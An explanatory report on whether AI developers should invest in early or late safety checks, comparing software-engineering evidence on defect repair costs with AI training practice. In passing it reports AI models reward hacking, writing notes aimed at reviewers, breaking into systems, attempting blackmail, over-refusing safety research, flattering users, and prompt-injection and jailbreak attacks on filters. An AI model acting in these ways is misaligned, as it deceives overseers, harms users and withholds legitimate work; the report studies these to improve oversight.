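# Cheap Early Safety Checks and Expensive Late Ones in AI Development

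## The question, and the stages at which a model can be checked

Companies that build large AI models test them for safety problems, such as a willingness to help with weapons or a habit of cheating on assigned tasks. Testing takes staff time, computing power and calendar time, and no company has enough of these to test everything, so each has to choose where in a model's development to focus its effort. It could review the training data and tasks before training starts, test partly trained versions, test the finished model, or monitor what happens once people use it.

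Early tests are often cheap and leave time for repairs, but they don't test the finished product. Late tests examine something closer to the real system, but by then the launch date is near and some ways of fixing the model are no longer available. Software engineers face the same choice. "Shifting left" means testing earlier in development, which is further left on a timeline. CNCF's glossary entry *Shift Left* gives the usual reason, which is that late faults can be harder and more expensive to fix. "Shifting right" means testing on the live system with real customers. Microsoft's *Shift right to test in production* says there is no full substitute for this.

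In this report, a *check* is any procedure for finding a safety problem, such as a test set, a review of training tasks, red-teaming (in which testers try to make the model misbehave), or monitoring of use. A *checkpoint*, which some companies call a snapshot, is a version of a model saved partway through training. A *gate* is a check whose result determines whether the model moves to the next stage. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes one example, a 24-hour review that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2026. A model goes through this review before the company's staff use it widely as an agent.

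### From training data to general release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into six stages, which often overlap. The stages below differ slightly because a company's staff usually get a new model before its customers do, and that period matters for testing.

Before training begins there is no model to test, so reviewers check the training data (text, images and code) and the training tasks. Many of these tasks are reinforcement learning environments, which give the model a problem, a simulated workspace to solve it in, and an automatic score for the attempt. Reviewers can filter dangerous knowledge out of the data. They can also search the tasks for loopholes that would let a model score well without doing the work; exploiting such loopholes is called reward hacking. Nearly everything can still change at this point, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on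 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the selection of pretraining data greatly affects what a system can do and what it tends to do. But reviewers have to guess what a model would learn from a task. Anthropic reviewed the environments for Claude Mythos Preview before training and fixed numerous faults. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the review missed some, and the company had not measured how effective the review was.

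In pretraining, the next stage, the model learns to predict its data over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can now run checkpoints through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among large AI developers, notes that a benchmark might not be informative before fine-tuning. Developers can still compare a checkpoint with earlier generations of models and investigate if it departs sharply from the usual pattern. They can change the remaining data, tighten security or stop the run. Removing something the model has already learned is harder, and the cleanest method is to go back to an earlier checkpoint and pay for the training again. Few would start over from nothing, since the data, labour and computing power for a leading system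 cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent. Testers can now examine its behaviour directly, because it answers questions and uses tools, and every attempt at a training task leaves a transcript. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an automated review of several hundred thousand such transcripts from the training of the model released in June 2026 as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Older Claude models summarised the transcripts, and researchers read the summaries at many points during training. Developers can still fix problems fairly directly at this stage, by correcting a faulty task, adding new ones or returning to a checkpoint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February 2026 after the model began writing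 notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Post-training has also become more important, because recent gains in capability have come increasingly from it and from extra computing power at the time of use. A pretraining checkpoint therefore lacks a growing share of what testers would want to examine.

In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model for real work, with real files and permissions, sometimes while training continues. The most worrying behaviour Anthropic saw in early versions of Mythos Preview appeared during complicated internal work of this kind and had not appeared in its test suite. Anthropic was still able to respond through training, by adding tasks that penalised the behaviour. But a model can already do damage at this stage. The Frontier Model Forum lists several risks that can arise before a public release,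 including unanticipated actions by a model with some autonomy and theft of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

A limited release gives access to the model to outsiders the company has chosen, such as trusted partners or hired red-teamers, often with caps on how much they can use it. These outsiders have tasks and habits that the staff do not. The company can still withdraw access or postpone the wider launch.

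General release brings the full range of users, including those who want to cause harm. The company can now monitor actual use and keep changing the system, though the quickest repairs are to the parts around the model. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra filters against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 against malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards and in 6.5% with the existing ones. Anthropic then built an updated set of safeguards, and no attack in the test succeeded. A company that publishes its weights for download gives up most of these options, because it cannot recall the copies.

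### What a check can get wrong, and what it costs

The *sensitivity* of a check is the probability that it finds a problem when one exists. A *false alarm* is a report of a problem that does not exist. An *escape* is a problem that passes every check and reaches use. Escapes happen even at companies that test extensively. After several Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given it no warning of misalignment this severe.

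Sensitivity is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the problems. One method is to test a check on known examples. Anthropic ran a key part of its training monitor on a collection of realistic reward hacks, and it caught about 90% of them often enough that the company would have treated them as a severe issue. That figure covers only kinds of cheating that somebody had already thought of. Software testers also use the problems found later to estimate how many a check missed. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* defines the "defect detection percentage" as the defects found at one level of testing, divided by those found at that level and by any means afterwards. If a review of training tasks finds 80 faults and later checks and users find another 20, the percentage is 80. This overstates the review's sensitivity because it leaves out faults that nobody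 ever finds, and it is available too late to help the model in question.

False alarms also cause problems, partly because someone has to decide which alarms are false. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated monitors' accurate warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

A comparison between an early check and a late one has to count four costs:

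1. Running the check. Comparisons based mostly on automated benchmarks take days, by the Frontier Model Forum's account, while a closer assessment of a model near a danger threshold can take a couple of weeks, or longer if something unexpected turns up. The alignment assessment of Mythos 5 drew on over a hundred hours of expert time.
2. Acting on a false alarm. Staff investigate a problem that does not exist, and in the meantime they may pause a training run or throw out a perfectly good task.
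3. Repairing a real problem. This can mean anything from editing one task to repeating months of training. Software engineers have long held that the price climbs steeply with delay, though the evidence for that is less solid than its reputation.
4. The harm done by an escape. It falls largely on people outside the company, and it is the hardest of the four to put a number on.

Manufacturers track similar costs. ASQ's *Cost of Quality (COQ)* divides the cost of quality into prevention, appraisal, internal failure and external failure. Appraisal corresponds to running checks, internal failure to repairs before release, and external failure to escapes. The scheme has no separate category for false alarms, but they need one here because an early check on an unfinished model may raise many of them.

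For a single check the four costs combine in a simple formula. Let *p* be the probability that a problem is present, *s* the sensitivity, and *f* the probability of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. Let *C*, *A*, *R* and *H* be the costs of running the check, acting on a false alarm, repairing a problem and suffering an escape. The expected cost is then

*C* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*A* + *p*·*s*·*R* + *p*·(1 − *s*)·*H*

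The last term applies in full only to the final check before use. Later checks can still catch a problem that an earlier one misses, so a weak early check does less damage than its sensitivity suggests. A good early check may also prevent few escapes, if a later one would have caught the same problems. Its benefit is then a smaller *R*.

### Early, cheap and artificial are three different things

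Early checks are often cheap and artificial, and late checks are often expensive and realistic. But a check's timing, cost and resemblance to real use can vary separately.

Reviewing training tasks is the earliest possible check, and it can be very laborious. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than its systems could vet them, and each warning needed a human decision. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from reward hacks to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair.

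A realistic safety test can be cheap, but only for a company that already has stored conversations with an older model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which the company removes the old model's last reply from each conversation, has the new model write another, and grades the result. After paying once for infrastructure, the company can reuse the conversations and the graders, whereas traditional tests need far more manual work on each set of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, applies the method to about 1.3 million conversations. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

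A late check can also be quick and artificial, as when a developer runs a multiple-choice biology test on the finished model a few days before launch.

The case for early checks therefore cannot rest on a low price for running them, and lateness alone does not make a check realistic.

### The case for each end

In its strongest form, the argument for spending effort early runs as follows:

1. Many of the problems that matter in a finished model already show in its training data, its training tasks or its checkpoints.
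2. A problem costs less to repair when the developer finds it early, because less training has been built on top of it.
3. Early results predict the finished model well enough that developers who act on them will not mostly be chasing false alarms.
4. Some harm can happen before release, through internal use or theft, and a check at the end comes too late to prevent it.
5. So an extra hour of testing prevents more harm, for the same total cost, near the start of development.

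The argument for spending it late has a similar shape:

1. Much of a model's behaviour depends on post-training, tools and safeguards, which do not exist in their final form until late.
2. Behaviour also depends on the conditions of use, and late checks can reproduce these better than early ones.
3. A serious escape costs far more than a late repair.
4. Developers can still do enough at a late stage, by adding safeguards, restricting access, training further or cancelling the release.
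5. So an extra hour of testing prevents more harm, for the same total cost, near the end.

The two conclusions contradict each other, but their premises could both be true. Repairs could take fewer resources early, while the worst behaviour shows only late. In the case of Mythos Preview, the three discarded days of training illustrate the first premise, and the internal work that exposed what the test suite had not illustrates the second. Which conclusion holds depends on quantities such as how much an early repair saves and how often an early result misleads.

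The argument for early checks looks weakest at its third premise, because a half-trained model may be a poor guide to the finished one. The argument for late checks looks weakest at its fourth, because a launch date puts pressure on everyone who might order a repair, and a filter around a model leaves the fault inside it. Much also depends on whether early and late checks catch the same problems. If they do, a developer can save money by dropping whichever check costs more overall. If they catch different problems, dropping either check lets through some that the other would not find.

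## Does a software fault cost more to fix the later it is found?

The argument for early checks assumes that early repairs are cheaper. Software engineers have assumed the same about software faults since the 1970s, and many put the difference at a factor of 100. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested this belief, which they called the *delayed issue effect*, on records from 171 software projects. They found no sign of a steep rise with delay. Other data do show steep rises, mostly in large or safety-critical systems and after release, so the answer seems to depend on the kind of software.

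### Boehm's curve

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, published the curve behind the belief that faults cost more to fix later in 1976 and again in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. It plots the relative cost of fixing a fault against the stage at which it is found, from requirements (the statement of what the software should do) through design, coding and testing to customer use. Boehm drew on data from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, where the cost rose about 100-fold even before delivery. He later added a second, flatter line for small projects.

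Nobody can recheck the curve because the four sources did not publish their data points. It is also unclear whether "cost" meant working time or money in the GTE and TRW data.

The usual explanation for the rise is that people build more work on a mistake the longer it goes unnoticed, and a late repair has to change that work too. McConnell (2001) wrote in *An Ounce of Prevention* that one wrong sentence in the requirements can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, dozens of wrong test cases and many pages of wrong user instructions. He gave the example of a hurried team that builds its printing feature on top of its screen display code. Three months later the users want better printing, but by then the two features are so intertwined that separating them is slow and risky. If this explanation is right, a mistake that nobody built on would cost about as much to fix after a year as after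 a day.

Delay can also make a fault harder to trace. *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* (2021), a review of research on automated testing, cites one study which noted that developers can more easily tell which change caused a problem if they hear of it right after making the change. But the review found mixed evidence on whether such testing speeds up repairs. After teams adopted it, issues were resolved at a higher rate in one study and more slowly in another.

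Boehm himself qualified the famous 100-to-1 ratio. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that a repair after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than one during requirements and design, and explained that they had added "often" deliberately. For small, noncritical systems, they put the ratio closer to 5 to 1. They also thought that good architecture could greatly reduce the rise in cost even in large critical systems, by confining most repairs to small, self-contained modules.

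### How the figures spread

Many people have repeated the claim with their own figures, some of which have very little evidence to support them. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004), one of the better-known papers, was written for NASA and sets the cost of fixing a requirements error during the requirements stage at 1 unit. The cost rises to 3–8 units in design, 7–16 in manufacturing, 21–78 in integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. These estimates apply to large systems of hardware and software, such as spacecraft and military aircraft, and one of the three methods used to produce them relied on a hypothetical project.

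The NASA paper also listed nine sources as earlier studies of the subject. Menzies and colleagues looked them up and found that only Boehm's 1981 book contained data from real projects. Four of the others were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and one extrapolated from fault counts on a single project. Another was missing from the bibliography, and the last, which had the steepest rise (from 1 to 1,000), contained no data. A wider search found only five later sources based on real projects, including the NASA paper itself, and one of the five seems to have relied on a survey.

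Software vendors often quote figures that appear in a textbook by Roger Pressman, which has sold over three million copies. It puts the relative cost of correcting an error at 1 during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing, and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman cites 1981 "course notes" from the IBM Systems Sciences Institute. Laurent Bossavit, who has written a book about weakly supported claims in software engineering, tried to trace the notes. His *Rubric* concludes that the institute was a training programme for IBM employees and did no research. An instructor there may have taken the ratios from another source. Any project data behind them date from 1981 at the latest and possibly from as early as 1967.

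Bossavit traces the citation from there in a companion note. By 2003 the course notes were being described as a "monograph". In 2006 a web article stated that the institute "has reported" the figures. The sentence was garbled and put the cost of a repair after release at up to 100 times that of one in the maintenance phase, which makes no sense because maintenance happens after release. Bossavit searched for part of that sentence and found about 130 matches on the web and nine in scholarly articles. The sentence still appears in *The True Cost of a Software Bug*, a page by the technology company Celerity. Some critics go too far in saying that the institute never existed, but nobody has produced the study.

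*Diseased disciplines*, also by Bossavit, examines another widely copied chart. The people who copied it had reversed its meaning. The original study had also not accurately recorded how long repairs took, so the study's author used averages from other studies. Anyone who counted the chart as new evidence was therefore counting some of the old evidence twice.

Critics disagree about how harshly to judge Boehm. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?*, Bossavit believes that Boehm misrepresented the few studies he cited, one of which found a 2-to-1 ratio in the opposite direction. In a review that shares the title *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* with the 2016 paper, Wilson (2021) calls the original work careful for its time. Wilson had taught the curve for over twenty years and found it in all four of the undergraduate textbooks he still owned. The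 dispute is hard to settle without the original data. Boehm's claim could still be true even if he cited the studies poorly, and newer projects have kept much better records.

### The test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues analysed data from projects that ran between 2006 and 2014 at 45 organisations in six countries. The software included banking systems, consumer applications and medical devices. Half the projects had six people or fewer and lasted 61 days or less. All of them followed the Team Software Process, a way of managing projects developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). Developers who follow it time their work with an electronic stopwatch and log the stage at which each fault entered the product and the stage at which they removed it. The database held 212 projects, and the researchers left out 41 that had too few faults.

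A fault here meant any change needed to correct a product after it was built, including fixing a spelling mistake found in review. About a quarter of the faults concerned documentation.

The researchers estimated the time to fix a fault with a simple division:

time to fix = time spent on the task ÷ number of faults found in it

The task is usually a review, an inspection or a test. If three people each spend half an hour reviewing a design and find six faults, the review took 90 minutes of work, or 15 minutes per fault. This figure therefore covers the time spent looking for the fault, repairing it and checking the repair.

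To compare stages, the researchers took all the faults that entered at one stage, such as design, and grouped them by the stage at which developers removed them. They then applied the Scott-Knott procedure, which splits the groups where their average times differ most. It accepts a split only if the difference is significant at 99% confidence and large enough to matter, meaning that a time picked at random from the slower side exceeds one from the faster side in at least about 60% of cases. It then repeats this on each side, and groups that it cannot separate share a rank. The researchers showed results only for pairs of stages with at least 30 faults.

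The table gives the median number of minutes per fault, with the 90th percentile in brackets. Only a tenth of the faults took longer than the time in brackets.

| Stage where the fault entered | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 (42) | 10 (40) | 33 (95) | 24 (126) | – |
| Design | 11 (37) | 11 (41) | 17 (75) | 13 (40) | 14 (44) |
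| Coding | 10 (35) | 12 (45) | 14 (58) | 13 (47) | 16 (60) |

Unit testing checks one small piece of code. Integration testing checks the pieces together, system testing checks the whole system (under heavy load, for example), and acceptance testing involves the users.

The median time to fix a requirements fault was 13 minutes when it was found in requirements review, 33 in integration test and 24 in system test. For a coding fault, the median rose from 10 minutes in code review to 16 in acceptance test. Almost all the groups shared a rank, so the procedure did not detect a difference between them. The one exception was faults introduced during planning, which took 8 minutes to fix in requirements review and 24 in unit test.

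Menzies and colleagues compare these results with increases of 37 to 250 times in the older literature. Both numbers also appear in the NASA paper's list of sources, where 37 comes from the source with no bibliography entry and 250 from one of the fictitious examples. Boehm's figure in that list is 50, still far above anything in the new data.

The paper's text is sometimes inconsistent with its tables, and the tables are more reliable. For example, 13 minutes is described in the text as 130% more than 10, when it is 30% more. The text also gives a rise of 2.16 to 4.37 times between two stages, where the table of medians shows 1.5.

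### How much the result rules out

The researchers defined the delayed issue effect strictly, as a claim that late faults are "very much more" difficult to resolve. A stage met this definition only if a repair there took longer than repairs at all the earlier stages added together, so a repair time that doubled at every stage would only just qualify. For a requirements fault, the medians of the six stages before integration test add up to 67 minutes, and the figure for integration test was 33 minutes. That is two and a half times the figure for requirements review, an increase that would surely matter to a project manager, but it is less than half the threshold.

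The absence of a statistically clear difference also doesn't show that repair times were equal, because they varied so much that a moderate rise would be hard to detect. For requirements faults removed in system test, the median was 24 minutes, but the middle half of the cases covered a range of 108 minutes. Four groups of faults have figures for both integration and system testing, and in all four, both medians are higher than the one for the earliest stage. The data rule out a typical rise of 50 or 100 times during development on projects like these, but a rise of 1.5 or 2.5 times would fit them well.

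The flat result is more convincing because the method should have exaggerated any late rise. Capers Jones (2021) pointed out in *Software Quality Metrics* that the cost per fault tends to rise through a series of tests even if repairs get no harder, because writing and running a test takes about the same time however many faults it finds, and later tests find fewer. A ten-hour test adds 12 minutes per fault if it finds 50 faults, and two hours per fault if it finds five. The formula that Menzies and colleagues used has this bias, as they acknowledged, yet they found little rise.

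The division also hides extremes, so an occasional disastrous repair would be hard to see in the figures. If one fault takes two hours and five others in the same session take two minutes each, all six go into the data at about 22 minutes.

The comparison is also between different faults, because each fault is fixed only once. The faults that reach system test are those that every earlier check missed, and they may be harder or easier to repair for reasons unrelated to delay.

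The choice of projects limits the result further. Most were small, and Boehm's own data had suggested a flatter curve for small projects. All used the same disciplined process, and their developers removed 44% of the faults before coding began. The programmer Hillel Wayne raised this objection in *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (2021), an issue of his newsletter Computer Things. Two of the paper's four authors worked at the institute that promotes the process, which they disclosed. The paper argued that the process mostly changes how a team records its work and could not have eliminated a widespread problem. It had no data from after delivery, the source of the most alarming ratios, but argued that older papers had also reported large rises before delivery, so some trace should have appeared.

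Menzies and colleagues suggested that the effect might have been limited to the punch-card era or to very large systems, or that modern tools and methods might have reduced it. They did not claim that it never occurs. They tried to look at narrower types of project, but the largest of these groups contained only 17 projects and the results were too noisy to use.

### Evidence from other systems

At a series of workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported cost ratios of 1 to 137 and 1 to 117 between fixing a fault early and fixing it after delivery on large projects. The participants were in a position to know, but they gave no raw data, so nobody else can check their figures.

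NASA's Johnson Space Center reported that the time to fix certain noncritical faults barely rose, from an average of 1.2 hours early in a project to 1.5 hours late in the project. Repair costs also rose only slowly during coding and testing on a missile defence system with a million lines of code, so they don't always rise steeply on large projects. Boehm attributed the slow rise to the developers' decision to deal with the riskiest parts of the architecture first.

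Data from Hughes Aircraft fall in between, and both sides have used them. McConnell cited them as proof that the old rule still held, because a requirements fault took ten times as much effort to correct in system testing as in requirements analysis. Menzies and colleagues took the same report, which covered over 66,000 faults, as evidence that the rise need not be exponential and that costs can even fall from one stage to the next. Both readings could be right, since a tenfold rise is large but far below a hundredfold one.

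More detailed evidence comes from CESAW, a research project at the SEI on the costs and benefits of static analysis (software that scans code for faults without running it). Jones and Nichols (2021), in *The CESAW dataset*, describe its records, which include 35,367 faults and come from the same repository as the 171 projects. Nichols (2020), in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development*, worked out the average time to fix a fault at three companies. In minutes, his figures come to:

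| Stage where developers fixed the fault | Avionics | Business intelligence | Design automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Code inspection | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Unit test | 26 | 19 | 19 |
| Integration test | 31 | 8 | 26 |
| System test | 236 | 9 | 13 |
| After release | 2 | 261 | 33 |

At the avionics company, a fault took about 44 times as long to fix in system test as in code review. At the business intelligence company, the average fix time hardly changed until release, then jumped to more than four hours. At the design automation company, it rose much more gently throughout. A few very long repairs can raise these averages, and Nichols did not separate the faults by the stage at which they were introduced. Some of the averages probably rest on a handful of cases, since the two-minute figure for avionics faults after release is otherwise hard to believe.

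Even so, the table weakens one explanation for the flat result in the 171 projects. These three companies also used the Team Software Process, so the process alone does not keep late repairs quick. The avionics projects were far larger than most of the 171, with 30 to 48 people on each, and their software was safety-critical. Nichols also separated the time spent running a test from the time spent fixing what it found, so the bias Capers Jones described cannot explain the jump.

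Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) also analyzed CESAW data but found a gentler increase. For 7,000 faults from one safety-critical project, it counted the stages between each fault's introduction and its discovery. Repair time rose roughly with the square root of that number, so a fault found four stages later took about twice as long to fix as one found one stage later. The analysis simplifies by treating all stages as equally far apart. Many of the repairs took less than five minutes, and less strict projects would not have recorded faults that small.

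*What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, covers the period after release, which the 171 projects left out. It compares 7,128 faults found after release with the same number found before, all from open-source projects on GitHub and matched by project. The median time to close a report was 14 days for faults found before release, and rose to 25 days after release for software in C and C++ and 28 for software in Java. Closing time is a poor measure of work, because a report can sit unread for weeks. The number of people involved in each repair barely changed, and the code changes were only slightly bigger. On this evidence, a late fault in ordinary open-source software takes about twice as long to deal with, but may well take less than twice the work.

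### What makes a repair expensive

The size of the increase varies too much for any single ratio to be useful, but repairs generally take more effort when a lot of other work depends on the mistake. In the 171 projects, the median for requirements faults rose by two and a half times between the first review and integration test, while the median for coding faults rose by 40%. After reading around the subject, Wayne thought the evidence tentatively favoured the idea that late faults take more effort to fix, chiefly because of design problems. He cited work by Dewayne Perry in which the slowest repairs, at six days or more, involved problems such as features that interfered with each other or a whole system that ran too slowly.

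The cost of a fix also depends on how easy the product is to change. The missile defence system's architecture kept most repairs local. A website's owner can replace the code within the hour, whereas the maker of a device with no internet connection may have to ask customers to post it back. A spacecraft may be impossible to repair, and McConnell mentions two American missions in 1999 that failed because of software errors and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) predicts that costs will rise most steeply when an error has spread into the architecture, contracts or data already in use, but this is a judgement, without measurements to support it.

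Software engineering therefore offers AI developers two useful questions, but no multiplier for estimating the cost of a late fix. The questions are how much training has been added since the fault was introduced, and whether anyone can remove the fault without repeating that training.

Even if the cost of fixing a fault rose steeply with delay, that alone would not determine how much early checking to do, because looking for faults also costs money. Shape of Code points out that people who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try out a program, and that some coding mistakes appear only when the parts are put together. The saving also depends on where a fault would otherwise have been found. At the avionics company, catching in code review a fault that would otherwise have lasted until system test saved nearly four hours, enough time for a good deal of reviewing. At the business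 intelligence company, it saved about four minutes, unless the fault would otherwise have reached a customer.

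## What it costs to repair a model late

Repairing a trained model late can take very little work or a great deal, depending mostly on whether the developer removes the fault or covers it. Removing a fault usually means repeating some training, so the work grows with the amount of training done since the fault arose, much as in Boehm's curve. Covering a fault, for instance by instructing the model not to do something, can be quick at any stage. Early checks therefore save the most work when the developer would otherwise have to remove the fault later, but developers often settle for covering it.

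### Repairs through training

Before training starts, reviewers can correct or delete a faulty task. This takes some of their time but no retraining, and the model never learns from the fault. Once training is under way, correcting the task stops the model from learning more from the fault, but what it has already learned stays in the weights. Such faults can have serious effects. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named their reinforcement learning environments as one source of their models' recent security incidents.

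Filtering the pretraining data also works only for a model that has not yet seen the data, so a developer who wants a filtered version of an existing model has to pretrain it again. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on a small model of 6.9 billion weights. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, or more than two years of work for a single chip. Their filter removed text about AI, in case models learn to misbehave by reading about AIs that misbehave. The researchers gave the models thousands of written scenarios, each with two possible actions. On the main set of questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%.

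Adding data worked better than removing it. Tice and colleagues kept the original text and added synthetic articles and stories about AIs that behave well, which cut the rate to 9%. They also tested adding these documents only at the end, in one billion extra tokens (word fragments) after the first 550 billion. After post-training, that model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen such documents throughout. A developer who finds this kind of problem late may therefore not have to repeat all of pretraining.

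Going back to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, removes everything the model has learned since then, good and bad. The checkpoint must come from before the problem began, so a company that rarely checks for problems may have to discard a lot of training.

The other option is to keep the model and train it further. How long this takes depends on how well the developer understands the cause of the fault. When a Claude model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing sets of training data and corrected it. But the company needed several months to develop a fix for blackmail, which some models attempted in test scenarios. Anthropic thinks this behaviour came from pretraining and that post-training had not suppressed it enough. The lateness of the repair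 explains at most part of the delay, because much of the work went into understanding the cause and designing new data, which an earlier repair would also have required.

Further training can also spoil the test that found the problem. If a developer trains a model on the scenarios that exposed its behaviour, the model may learn to behave well only in those scenarios. Anthropic tries to avoid this by keeping three sets of situations apart: those in which audits and monitoring reveal the problem, a simple test that recreates it and guides the repair, and new training data that resembles neither. After Mythos Preview misbehaved in internal use, the company added tasks that rewarded the model only for avoiding such behaviour. Rewarding it for finishing the job as well might have taught it to misbehave less visibly. Anthropic has deliberately not tried to fix some problems, such as models acting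 as whistleblowers, because it has not studied their causes closely enough.

AI systems may soon do much of the work of repairing models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures significantly and largely preserved the models' general abilities. This could make further training much cheaper, but only for failures that people already know how to measure.

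### Repairs around a finished model

Anthropic made a late repair that took little effort before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In one of its tests, a Claude model plays a user who talks about suicide or self-harm over several messages, and a grader judges whether the tested model responds appropriately throughout. Without special instructions, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 58% of conversations, compared with 70% for the older Mythos Preview. Each figure has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points, but experts who read the conversations also found Fable 5 slightly weaker. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, which clinicians dispute, and more often labeled users' distress with a diagnosis they hadn't mentioned.

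The company responded by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer service. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. With the new prompt, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 96% of the test conversations. The change required no training, and its side effects seem small. On claude.ai, the model refused 0.45% of harmless requests on the subject, compared with none without the prompt.

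The prompt reduced the substitute suggestions and the diagnoses, but it had less effect on the model's tendency to agree that self-harm is an effective way of coping. Anthropic left that problem to consider when training later models.

The prompt also protects only people who use claude.ai. Other companies build products on the same model through Anthropic's API, a connection for software developers, without the claude.ai prompt. Anthropic encourages developers to add similar safeguards, but some may not, so even simple corrections can fail to reach these products. For example, the claude.ai prompt directs users to a working helpline for eating disorders, but the model may still recommend a discontinued one through the API.

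Patching the prompt can also delay a proper repair. Anthropic had already reported the substitute suggestions in earlier models, and they became more frequent in this one. Anthropic also relied on the prompt to correct how the model handled eating disorders and drug doses, and again left the underlying behaviour to future training. Until that training happens, each new model may need the same patch.

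Filters are another quick repair. Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's filters within two days of release. The filters against hacking also made a large difference in a test where an automated attacker sought help with short hacking tasks by splitting them into smaller pieces. The attacker completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Claude Opus 4.8 and that model's usual safeguards. But the ability to hack remains in the weights, and people who get past the filters can use it. Within hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a way to get answers to single questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete one.

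A company can also restrict access to the model or withdraw it, which keeps people from encountering the fault but doesn't fix it. Returning to the previous version is quick if that version was acceptable. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users excessively. The opinion piece *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* blames the flattery on training with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and argues that GPT-4o contributed to delusions and suicides even after the withdrawal. If that is right, the older version already had a milder form of the fault, and going back to it only partly repaired the problem.

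### Why published weights rule out most late repairs

System prompts, filters and access limits work because the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without these protections. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people use it, so only a repair made before publication is certain to reach every copy.

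After that, users have only the safety built into the weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can change them through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes the view that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses dangerous abilities without removing them. Later fine-tuning can remove the wrapper.

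Knowledge is harder to train into a model that never had it. The survey also describes an experiment on models with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had filtered information about biological threats out of the pretraining data. The models still resisted misuse after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material. Developers who plan to publish weights therefore have an unusually strong reason to check their pretraining data. Filtering works better for dangerous knowledge than for bad habits, because a developer can delete documents about pathogens but would struggle to find every document that might teach a model to deceive.

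### Does safety last longer if developers build it in early?

Experiments on small models partly support the idea that safety training has longer-lasting effects when it is done during pretraining than when it is done afterwards, which would give developers another reason to act early. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models of 1.7 billion weights that had gone through the same safety training after pretraining. One had also learned from safety material during pretraining, such as rewritten versions of harmful web pages. Both behaved well at first, but were then fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The model without the early safety material became much more willing to help with harmful requests, while the other changed little.

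The safer model was also less capable. To get around this, Shang and colleagues had an ordinary model write its own answers to safety prompts and trained it to choose words more like the safer model does. After the mathematics training, this model's compliance with harmful requests rose by 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 for a model that had received only the usual safety training. It also averaged 48.2% on tests of general ability, against 27.4% for the safer model. Developers may therefore be able to add some of the durability after pretraining.

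Mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training, also looks promising. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model with the same examples of reasoning about safe and unsafe requests, introduced at different stages. When they used the examples for fine-tuning, the model complied with 22.8% of harmful requests, no better than with standard fine-tuning data. Using them in mid-training instead lowered compliance to 7.5%. With a fuller version of the method, compliance was only 7.6% even after fine-tuning on general tasks alone.

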